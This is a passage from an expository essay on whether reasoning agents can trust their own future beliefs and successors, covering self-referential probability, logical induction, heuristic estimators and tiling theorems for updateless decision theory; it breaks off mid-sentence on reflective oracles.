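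Philosophers have found similar limits by asking which combinations of credences, or degrees of belief, are rational. In 2013, Michael Caie argued that a rational agent may have to violate the laws of probability. Let C be the sentence "your credence in C is below 0.5", and suppose you know your own credences exactly. If your credence in C is below 0.5, you know that C is true and should have credence 1. If it is 0.5 or more, you know that C is false and should have credence 0, so whatever credence you have in C, you should have a different one.

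Caie's solution was to allow a credence of 0.5 in C and 1 in its negation. These add up to 1.5, but the agent is then correctly certain that C is false. This pair is also more accurate than any coherent pair by a standard measure, the sum of the squared distances between the credences and the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one). Its total is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25, while the best coherent pair, 0.5 for both, has a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

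Christiano's ℙ is coherent but lacks exact self-knowledge. For an agent that has to act on its probabilities, this seems better than giving up coherence, since someone who offers bets at incoherent odds can lose money whatever happens. Caie's use of accuracy is also questionable because it counts the effect of a credence on the facts. By the same standard, an agent should adopt a plainly false belief if that would make several of its other beliefs accurate.

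Even imperfect self-knowledge can make a system inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues show that their basic system becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom "if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1". The corresponding axiom for probabilities below 1 also makes it inconsistent. But one can consistently add the converse of the first axiom, that if one is certain of being certain of φ, then one is certain of φ. Proof systems lack this modest form of self-trust. The corresponding statement for provability is □□φ → □φ, which, by Löb's theorem, a system proves only if it proves □φ.

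Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger form of self-trust in 1984. On the supposition that your future credence in φ will be a, your present credence in φ should also be a. A well-known exception is that if you expect to take a drug that will convince you that you can fly, you shouldn't defer to that future conviction. Cieśliński and colleagues show that the version about one's *present* credences, which van Fraassen considered uncontroversial, is inconsistent with their basic axioms. Take a sentence λ equivalent to P(λ) < 1. On the supposition that P(λ) = 1, λ is false and should have credence 0, but the principle requires credence 1. The supposition must therefore have probability 0. But the supposition is equivalent to ¬λ, so λ has probability 1. The system has thus proved P(λ) = 1, so by Necessitation the supposition has probability 1 as well as 0.

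They also show that if an agent satisfies van Fraassen's principle exactly and its credences will be the same at a later time, it can't be certain that they will be the same. An agent that defers in this way to an identical successor therefore can't be certain that the successor is identical.

Using ranges of credences doesn't help if the ranges have sharp endpoints, as Catrin Campbell-Moore showed for a version of the principle in which the future credence only has to lie between a and b. For L with a threshold of 0.9, ℙ gives a 10 percent probability to P(L) ≥ 0.9, and L is certainly false given that P(L) ≥ 0.9. A successor that bet on L whenever P(L) was at least 0.9 would therefore lose every bet it made. The valve calculation is still correct for such a sentence, because the successor has only a 10 percent chance of making the bet. But the calculation only bounds how often the successor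 acts *and* is wrong, not how often it is wrong when it acts.

Campbell-Moore has also developed an approach that leaves some probabilities undetermined. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, the approach may settle only that a sentence's probability is at least 0 and at most 1, not whether it is above 0 or below 1. She uses a truth predicate to state principles of self-knowledge, whereas other writers move directly between a sentence and a statement about its probability. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* likewise proposes probability intervals for mathematical sentences, as a way around the obstacle that also works for inconsistent theories. MIRI objected to earlier theories that left the truth of some sentences undefined, because the language in those theories cannot test whether a sentence is undefined, and many ordinary sentences about the system itself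 are undefined as well as the paradoxical ones.

### Certain that someone will press the button

Probabilities don't prevent procrastination either. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent can ask an oracle whether the probability that a program outputs 1 is above or below a given threshold, even if that program consults the same oracle. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. An agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. Otherwise, it may either press the button or not.

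Let Bᵢ be the statement that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Suppose Bᵢ had a probability below 1. Then Bᵢ₊₁ would too, since Bᵢ is true whenever Bᵢ₊₁ is. Agent i would then have to press the button, so Bᵢ would have probability 1, which contradicts the assumption. So every Bᵢ has probability 1, and every agent may leave the button alone. The oracle can consistently be certain that someone presses the button while nobody does.

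With no deadline, an agent's probabilities can agree with its successors' without any of them being right. One participant in the discussion found it hard to take this case seriously, because it seems unreasonable to expect right answers in decision problems that go on forever. That is a fair point about agents with a deadline, since the rule makes the last of them press the button, but the problem remains for agents without one.

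Fallenstein found the same failure in Christiano's logic. A coherent ℙ can give probability 0 to "agent n presses the button" for each ordinary number n, and probability 1 to "some agent presses the button". Such a ℙ puts all its probability on models that contain nonstandard numbers, in which the agent that presses the button comes after all the ordinary ones.

The obvious repair is to require that the probability of "some agent presses the button" be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n agents does. Cieśliński and colleagues examine a system with an axiom of this kind. The system is consistent, but there is a property for which it proves that some number has the property and also proves, for each number separately, that the number lacks it. They consider this "almost as bad as full inconsistency".

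One can instead require arithmetical sentences to be about the ordinary natural numbers, as Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir did in their theory of probabilities for a language that contains arithmetic. Every true sentence of arithmetic then has probability 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can define such a probability for the whole language, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Gaifman and Snir proposed calling a probability definable if its values for the simplest empirical sentences can be defined. Those values determine the probabilities of all other sentences, but no formula of arithmetic can define the full set.

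## Can a computable learner come to trust its own future beliefs?

The probability assignment ℙ from the last section describes itself almost perfectly, but no program can compute it. It also leaves nothing to learn, since it already gives every theorem probability 1. A real reasoner changes its mind about mathematics as it calculates, so it needs to know how far to trust conclusions it has not reached yet. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published an algorithm that gives every sentence a probability and revises these probabilities day by day. They proved that in the long run it trusts its own later probabilities, including those it will reach only after much more computation. They call any process that meets their criterion a logical inductor. In 2026, Levine still presented logical induction as an answer to logical uncertainty.

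Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a program to assign reasonable probabilities to sentences long before it finds proofs. A program can easily get every theorem right eventually by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing this to 1 when it finds a proof, but its probabilities are useless until then.

### Sentences as shares

The algorithm runs a market in which every sentence φ has a share. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the algorithm sets a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1, at which it must both buy and sell. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 percent. A theorem prover gradually lists the consequences of a theory T, such as PA. By day n it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

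The algorithm trades with programs called traders. Each day, a trader produces orders that may depend on all the prices so far, including that day's. It must produce them in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Many sentences are still unsettled on any given day, so a trader's net worth is uncertain. The criterion is therefore based on the trader's net worth under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with what the theorem prover has listed so far. A trader exploits the market if these figures, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

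Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader that bought one share a day would risk a few dollars at first, but once the theorem prover had listed the sentence, every further share would bring a certain profit of 50 cents. The trader would exploit the market, so a logical inductor can't keep this price.

Traders can also profit from prices that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the theorem prover then lists "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling, even if T never proves either sentence.

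### How the algorithm finds its prices

With a single trader, the algorithm works out how the trader's orders would depend on the day's prices, then looks for prices at which those orders can't make money. To show that such prices exist, we can define an adjustment that raises the price of every share the trader would buy and lowers the price of every share it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, so does the adjustment, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit, whatever turns out to be true.

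These exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm searches for fractions that are close enough. It tries one finite list of prices after another until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader therefore gains less than $1 in total.

The algorithm handles all traders at once by merging them into one. A program can list all polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any program that exceeds its limit. On day n, the algorithm considers the first n traders on the list. It makes a copy of each trader for each budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down the copy's orders so that the copy can never lose more than its budget. It then adds up all the copies' orders, weighting those of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ.

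With these weights, all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the merged trader would too, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains. But the algorithm sets its prices so that the merged trader never gains as much as $1. So no trader on the list can exploit the market, and the algorithm is a logical inductor.

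### Learning faster than the theorem prover

The price of each sentence converges to a limit, P∞(φ). If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy one share each time the price was low, sell it when the price was high, and make at least 20 cents each time. Similar arguments show that the limits are coherent in the sense of the last section, so every theorem has a limiting probability of 1 and every contradiction has a limiting probability of 0.

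The learner can become confident of theorems before it sees their proofs. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... be theorems of T that a program can write down in polynomial time. However long their proofs are, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows. For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but T can't prove this in general. T can still prove it for each input n, because a proof can trace the program's run on that input. The theorem prover might not prove the nth case until day 2ⁿ, but for large n the learner is nearly certain of it by day n. Otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in these theorems for too little, and each share would eventually pay out. The mathematician G. H. Hardy could have come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas in much the same way, by checking enough of the earlier ones.

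Even if the learner can't tell which of the three numbers the program will output, its probabilities for them add up to nearly 1. If no trader can find a pattern in certain very late digits of π, the learner gives each of those digits about a 10 percent chance of being a 7.

Its probabilities are also well calibrated, with an exception. If it gives about 80 percent to infinitely many sentences in such a series, and the proportion of true ones among them settles down, it settles at 80 percent. But the proportion may never settle. For example, the sentences could come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with an unpredictable digit of π determining whether each block is all true or all false. A probability of 50 percent is reasonable for every sentence, yet after a billion true ones in a row the learner looks badly calibrated. This problem disappears when predictions are spaced far enough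 apart for the learner to find out how each one turned out before it makes the next.

### Each length, but not every length

As before, let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If T is consistent and f is any computable function, then

Pₙ(Con(f(n))) → 1.

The function f can grow arbitrarily fast. Each statement Con(f(n)) is a theorem of T, and it is easy to write down because it contains the formula for f rather than the enormous number f(n). The result therefore follows from the one about theorems with long proofs.

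The learner therefore doesn't need the very long proofs that an agent acting only on proofs would have to find for these statements. It can also come to trust a theory stronger than its own. If ZFC is consistent, a learner whose theorem prover uses only PA becomes confident that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols.

The learner also recognises inconsistent theories, so it isn't simply assuming that every theory is consistent until somebody finds a contradiction. If a program can efficiently list a series of inconsistent theories, the probability the learner assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

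By contrast, the statement that Con(n) holds for *every* n has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. To see why it can't be 1, suppose the price of "T is inconsistent" fell towards zero. A trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Since T can't refute its own inconsistency, there would always be a labelling under which all of these shares were worth $1, so the trader's possible net worth would have no upper limit. If T is consistent, the trader never receives any money, but the criterion counts every possibility that the theorem prover hasn't excluded, and the theorem prover can never exclude a nonstandard number that codes a contradiction.

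The learner therefore becomes nearly certain that T has no proof of a contradiction up to any length one can name. But it always has some doubt that T is consistent, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will even consider this likely. Similarly, if a program never halts but T can't prove this, the learner always gives some probability to the program halting, but learns not to expect it to halt within f(n) steps.

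A better algorithm couldn't simply remove the doubt. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process can approach probabilities that meet three conditions: they are at least weakly coherent, every sentence that T can't refute has a probability above zero, and every general statement whose instances are all true has probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the third condition.

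Designers who believe that T is consistent can give the learner this belief by conditioning on it, which means using the learner's probabilities given that T is consistent. This produces a logical inductor for T with the consistency statement added. But conditioning on the false statement that T is *inconsistent* also produces a logical inductor, for the consistent but unsound theory formed by adding that statement to T. Both inductors meet the market criterion, so the designers have to choose between the true axiom and the false one.

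### A price that depends on itself

The learner's prices are the output of a program, so T can express statements about them. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... be sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time, and let a and b be two probabilities. For some small margins δₙ and εₙ that both shrink to zero,

- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

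This resembles the 2013 reflection principle, but now a program can compute the probabilities. The learner still doesn't know its own probabilities exactly.

This uncertainty matters for the sentence Qₙ, "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.5". If the price were 40 cents, Qₙ would be true, and anyone who bought a share would gain 60 cents. If the price were 60 cents, Qₙ would be false, and anyone who sold a share would gain 60 cents. Qₙ would also be false at exactly 50 cents, so sellers would gain 50 cents. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would therefore always make money.

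The continuity rule excludes this trader. A permitted trader could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change gradually from buying to selling in between, doing nothing at 50 cents. If the price were 49 cents or less on infinitely many days, the permitted trader would gain at least 51 cents each time, so the price can be that low on only finitely many days. For the same reason, it can be 51 cents or more on only finitely many days. The same argument applies to traders that make the switch within a tenth of a cent, or a thousandth, so Pₙ(Qₙ) approaches 0.5.

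Each Qₙ is still either true or false, because the actual price is either below 50 cents or not. A trader that could predict which sentences are true would make money, but the learner's prices prevent any trader from doing so indefinitely. If the proportion of true sentences among Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, ... converges, it converges to one half. With a threshold of 80 cents, the price would approach 80 cents and the proportion would be 80 percent.

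The last section showed that any program must be badly wrong about some sentence that mentions the program's own estimate. This includes the learner, whose probability for Qₙ on day n is about 0.5 away from the truth. But once the learner has calculated what that probability was, it can correct the error by moving its probability for Qₙ to 0 or 1.

### Deferring to later beliefs

Let m be a later day, chosen by some computable rule such as m = 2n or m = 2ⁿ. The rule may be any function f with f(n) > n, as long as calculating f(n) takes time at most polynomial in f(n) itself. To express what the learner expects its later probability to be, let Eₙ(X) be its expected value on day n for a quantity X between 0 and 1. Formally, this is the average of its probabilities that X is greater than 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, up to (n − 1)/n. Then, writing ≈ for a difference that shrinks to zero as n grows,

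Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)).

The learner's present probability for a statement is nearly equal to the probability it expects to have later. For example, it may know that by day m it will have calculated a certain digit of π. It now expects a 10 percent chance that its probability for "the digit is a 7" will rise to 1 and a 90 percent chance that it will fall to 0. The average is 10 percent, which matches its probability today. If the average were 30 percent while today's probability was still 10 percent, a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7 would be too cheap today.

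This isn't yet trust, because the average could be right even if high later probabilities were no sign of truth. The self-trust theorem deals with this. Roughly, it concerns the learner's present probability for φₙ on the supposition that its later probability will be greater than p, and guarantees that this is at least about p. The exact statement uses a weight w that depends on the later probability:

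- w = 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) ≤ p;
- w = (Pₘ(φₙ) − p)/δ if Pₘ(φₙ) is between p and p + δ;
- w = 1 if Pₘ(φₙ) ≥ p + δ.

Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · w) ≳ p · Eₙ(w),

where ≳ allows the left side to be smaller by an amount that shrinks to zero. Suppose p is 0.95, and that the expected value of w is 0.4 because the learner thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its later probability will be well above 0.95. Then it gives a probability of at least about 0.38 to the combination of this happening and φₙ being true. So if φₙ is "the water tank will survive the next flood", and the learner supposes that a year of further calculation will make it 95 percent confident, it is already about 95 percent confident on that supposition, even if its present probability for φₙ is low.

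The theorem follows from results already described. Today's expected value of 1(φₙ) · w is nearly equal to the value the learner expects to give it on day m. Because w depends on Pₘ(φₙ), the learner will know w almost exactly by then and will value 1(φₙ) · w at about w · Pₘ(φₙ). Whenever w is above 0, Pₘ(φₙ) is above p, so w · Pₘ(φₙ) is at least p · w. The argument would fail if w jumped from 0 to 1 at p, because the learner can't tell which side of p its probability is on when the two are almost equal.

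A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let Rₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day m is below 0.5". Supposing the price will be 0.5 or more, Rₙ is false, so the learner should give it a probability of 0. The gradual weight avoids this problem. When p = 0.5, w is almost 0 because the learner expects the price to be very close to 0.5, so both sides of the inequality are close to 0. When p = 0.49 and δ is small, w is almost 1, and the learner gives Rₙ a probability of about 0.5, which is above 0.49.

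The self-trust theorem shows that an agent can trust the beliefs of a successor that has learned more than it has, provided that the successor's beliefs come from the same program and the agent has run for long enough. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the agent never accepts "if my later probability for φ is high, then φ" as a theorem for every φ. It only expects its confident later beliefs to be true roughly as often as their probabilities imply.

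### No guarantee for any particular day

All these theorems concern what happens as n grows without limit. They do not give a day by which the learner will be within, say, 1 percent of the right answer. A logical inductor whose probabilities on day 23 are all changed to zero is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only a limited profit from one bad day. The same is true of any finite number of bad days, even a million years of them.

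No one can fix this by calculating how long the learner needs for each theorem. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every margin, a day after which the learner's probability for φ would stay within that margin of 1 if φ were a theorem. We could then find out whether φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin and a day after the computed deadline on which the probability was more than that margin below 1. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting probability is below 1, so the second search would succeed. One search would therefore always give the answer, but no program can decide which sentences are theorems of a theory like PA.

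The algorithm is also far too slow to run. To find a day's prices, it tries one list after another, and for each list it checks the merged trader's gains under every labelling of the sentences being traded. With only 300 sentences there are 2³⁰⁰ labellings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A cleverer search might need less time, but Garrabrant and colleagues never intended the algorithm for practical use. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. No program can carry out that theory exactly, but many practical methods share its basic idea of consulting many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity.

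So the algorithm is best understood as a proof that a computable learner can trust itself, and that the theorems of Gödel and Löb don't rule out such trust. It gives no reason to trust a particular machine on a particular day.

A more recent approach to self-prediction also depends on limits. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) studies players who must predict opponents who are also predicting them. It uses the oracles from the last section to construct a class of strategies rich enough for this mutual prediction. With the same method, it constructs an agent that predicts its own behaviour and has consistent beliefs about its own policy. The strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach the right answers through repeated revision, but it may have no way to compute when its answers are close enough. The same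 is true for a program approximating the limiting prices of a logical inductor.

### Estimates from arguments that fall short of proof

A logical inductor learns from the results of a theorem prover. Mathematicians often reach a good guess more directly, by finding a reason why a statement should be true. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose turning such reasoning into a program. A proof checker given an invalid proof provides no information about whether the statement is true. Their heuristic estimator would take a statement and any number of arguments, and would always return a best guess at the statement's probability, which further arguments could change.

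The main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with a probability of about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, and infinitely many overall. No one has proved that there are infinitely many. The estimate uses the presumption of independence, which treats two things as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. Some connections are known in this case. For example, x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime. Together, the known connections raise the estimate by only about 30 percent.

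The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. That prediction has to be dropped once someone points out that one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. An estimator can therefore give a false statement a probability of 1 and later have to revise it. Its probabilities account for chance if its presumptions are right, but not for the risk that the presumptions are wrong.

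Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should give the right value for constants, estimate a sum as the sum of its estimates for the terms, respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, give the same answer when someone repeats or reorders the arguments, and presume independence when no argument suggests a connection. These properties are hard to satisfy together. For example, an estimator that always chooses the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible fails the requirement about sums. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the four combinations of values must occur, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but this estimator gives each combination a probability of one half, for a total of 2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six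 properties.

Löb's theorem may not apply to an estimator of this kind. Löb's proof needs the rule that proofs of A and of "if A, then B" combine into a proof of B. Heuristic arguments don't always combine this way. One set of arguments may make A nearly certain and another may make "if A, then B" nearly certain, but the two sets may undermine each other when the estimator considers them together. For a single fixed set of arguments, the estimates for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, which was the assumption behind Armstrong's counterexample to a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. But this is speculation until someone has an estimator to test it on.

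Heuristic arguments are common in number theory and computer science, but according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), little earlier work tried to formalise their rules. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes, as a further property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors easily. If it could easily predict that its estimates for some family of quantities were 30 percent too low, it should already have raised them. This is close to the requirement that the probability a logical inductor assigns now equal the probability it expects to assign later.

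Christiano and colleagues expect that valid arguments will sometimes make any estimator's estimates worse, even if it has all these properties. For example, suppose a quantity is the sum of two large parts that cancel exactly, and the estimator starts with the correct guess of 0. A valid argument that the first part is large and positive would move the estimate away from 0, and the estimate would return to 0 only when someone supplied the argument about the second part.

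## Does trust in future beliefs justify trust in a successor's decisions?

A logical inductor comes to expect that its later probabilities will be about right, but it only assigns probabilities, while an agent also has to make choices. A successor with accurate beliefs can still choose badly by the standards of the agent that built it. For example, a successor with a different goal might know exactly when a water tank will overflow and want the overflow to happen.

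If an agent and its successor share a goal, trust in the successor's beliefs often does justify trust in its decisions. Suppose the agent can decide now whether to open the valve tomorrow, or leave that decision to its successor. By tomorrow, the successor will have worked out which option is worth 0.9 and which is worth 0.3. The agent can't yet tell, so it values each at the average, 0.6. If it trusts the successor's estimates, it expects 0.9 from leaving the decision to the successor and only 0.6 from deciding now, so it has no reason to interfere.

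This reasoning can fail when other agents react to a prediction of the choice. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and otherwise nothing. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. After the coin lands heads, paying just loses $10, so a successor that sees the coin and then maximises its expected utility will refuse. The successor's beliefs about the coin and the cost are correct, but before the flip the agent would have wanted to rewrite it so that it pays.

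### Choosing as one would have committed to choose

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given a set of possible modifications to the other agent, it would not prefer to make any of them. Their theorems are about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. It calculates expected utility with its prior, the probabilities it had before making any observations. It therefore pays Omega, and its earlier self has no reason to modify it.

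A policy assigns an action to every possible observation. An agent using UDT 1.1, one version of the theory, compares whole policies and adopts the best one. An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses only the action for its current observation and treats what it would do given other observations as uncertain.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks it to press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 presses green twice. UDT 1.0 presses red if it is more than two-thirds sure that its other press is red, because red then has the higher expected payoff (more than $3.33, versus less than $3.33 for green).

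The first theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification if the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Suppose a robot's policy is to solder its own circuits tonight so that it will open the valve tomorrow. It could instead pretend to solder, in a way no observer could detect, and then open the valve tomorrow by choice. Both policies produce the same outward behaviour, so they are equally good. Any theorem of this kind needs some assumption about fairness, because a world that rewarded agents for rewriting themselves would give every agent a reason to do it.

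But UDT 1.1 makes all its decisions in one calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. The theorem therefore doesn't satisfy the Vingean principle.

The second theorem, about UDT 1.0, assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action in it also looks at least as good when judged separately. Suppose the agent strictly preferred a self-modifying action. The policy with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification would be equally good overall, so by the assumption its action would look at least as good too, which contradicts the strict preference. The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Demski and colleagues themselves call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent trusts itself only if it is assumed never to fall into traps like the red button.

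### An agent that reasons about its own rule

In the third theorem, a UDT 1.0 agent reasons about how it makes decisions and concludes that it doesn't need to modify itself. Suppose the robot acts tonight and will have to act again if the flood alarm sounds tomorrow. It could solder tonight to force itself to open the valve when it hears the alarm. The theorem allows only self-modifications like this one, which fix the response to a single other observation and can't force a further self-modification.

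Let E(...) be the expected utility according to the robot's prior, on the supposition in the brackets. An ordinary action is one that isn't a self-modification. The proof shows that soldering is worth no more than the best ordinary action tonight.

1. E(solder) = E(pretend to solder, and open the valve at the alarm). This is a stricter fairness assumption. Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as being about to give that response anyway.
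2. This is at most E(best pair), where the best pair is the best combination of an ordinary action tonight and a response to the alarm. That follows from the meaning of "best".
3. E(best pair) is at most the value of the best ordinary action tonight, on the supposition that the robot's response to the alarm will be *whichever response belongs to the best pair*. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax. The robot may not know which response that is, but it must expect to do at least as well as if it knew.
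4. The robot can replace "whichever response belongs to the best pair" with "whichever response looks best on its own". This assumes that the robot is certain the two descriptions pick out the same response.
5. The robot is already certain that it will choose whichever response looks best on its own, because it knows that it follows UDT 1.0. Supposing this therefore changes nothing, and what remains is the expected utility of the best ordinary action tonight.

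The robot only has to know the rule by which it will decide whether to open the valve. It doesn't have to predict the decision, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle in a way that the first one isn't.

Step 4 still excludes the red-button trap. If an agent is nearly sure that its other press is red, then red looks best on its own, but the agent would do better to force both presses to be green, which is the best pair. In an earlier version of the theorem, Demski and colleagues assumed that learning one choice never changes which other choice is best. That would exclude the two-button game altogether, because the best press is always the same color as the other one. The newer assumption allows the game if the agent is optimistic enough to press green anyway.

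### What the theorem asks of the agent

Step 3 is the most questionable. Suppose opening the valve at the alarm seems worth 0.7 and leaving it shut 0.6. The robot hasn't finished its calculations, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will decide to leave the valve shut. If it still values that outcome at 0.6, it expects 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68 from deciding later, so it would rather force the valve open now, for 0.7. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they think it almost violates the Vingean principle.

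Trust in future beliefs might make this assumption easier to accept. If the robot calculated that it should leave the valve shut, then leaving it shut would presumably be worth more than 0.6. A robot that trusted its later estimates would take this into account, like the agent that expected 0.9 from leaving the valve to its successor. But the theorem assumes that the robot expects its choice to be this good, and does not derive that expectation from how the robot learns.

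Another problem is that the robot has to estimate its own estimates. Demski and colleagues suggest that Christiano's self-describing probabilities could make this consistent. But no program can compute those probabilities, so the improved theorem would still not apply to a real machine.

The permitted self-modifications are also very narrow. They must be certain to work and can't depend on the current policy, so replacing the agent's whole program is not covered. Demski and colleagues expect later theorems can relax these limits, but not remove them entirely for agents that learn. A learner can try a temporary change and see what happens, but it can never finish observing the consequences of a permanent one. They describe their results as mathematical sketches, and the third result is best read as a list of things an agent would have to believe about itself, most of which remain to be justified.

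### What blocks an extension to logical inductors

UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, which causes a problem if a logical inductor replaces the ideal prior. A logical inductor is computable and can estimate its own probabilities, but its earliest probabilities can be almost anything. An agent that kept to commitments based on them would make no use of what it worked out later.

Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to illustrate what the agent should do instead. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you see some practice flips first. If, on tails, Omega considers what you would have done after seeing the same practice flips, you should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. At 10/11, the expected loss from paying $10 on heads equals the expected gain from receiving $100 on tails. After ten heads in ten practice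 flips, the probability of heads is 11/12, so you should refuse. But if Omega averages over all the practice flips you might have seen, you should pay whatever you saw. UDT thus uses the evidence exactly when Omega's prediction depends on it. A logical inductor should treat the results of its own calculations in the same way, but it isn't clear how to achieve this, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation for an agent that is only thinking.

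One answer is to treat the inductor's complete list of prices on a given day as its observation. But the sentence needed to state this list is far longer than any sentence on it, so the inductor has no price for the observations its policy depends on. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification called Bayesian Logical Induction, which uses two rules to set prices for these long sentences.

- On the supposition that tomorrow's price list will be Q, today's price for φ is the price that Q gives it.
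- Today's price for φ is the average of the prices on all possible lists for tomorrow, weighted by how probable each list is today.

Every change in prices then counts as learning from observing the new list. But the rules are too weak, because an inductor can satisfy them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. It would then have considered any actual change impossible.

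The agent also has to judge what would happen if it took a particular action on seeing a particular price list, and the sentences describing this are again too long for the inductor to price. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further requirements would help: that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, and that confidence in a general statement carries over to its instances, including very long ones. In 2023, Martín Soto and Demski defined a version of UDT for logical inductors, but it was not very good and didn't lead to a tiling theorem. Work published later in 2025 made progress on the related problem of how an agent can predict a world that contains it, though not on logical inductors.

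### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), paradoxes like the liar make it impossible, in a certain sense, for an agent's model of the world to be accurate. This matters for decisions, as in the game Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose the players are programs that know each other's code. If the second could predict that the first will choose heads, it would choose tails. But if the first could predict that, it would choose tails too. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither ever finishes.

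In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) solved this problem with the kind of oracle from the button example. Programs can query it about each other's output probabilities, and it may answer at random when a probability equals the threshold in the query.

Random answers let the oracle avoid the liar paradox. Suppose a program M asks the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle said yes more than half the time, M would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always say no. If it said yes less than half the time, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always say yes. The only consistent oracle says yes exactly half the time, and M then outputs 1 exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can be consistent for all such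 programs at once.

An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

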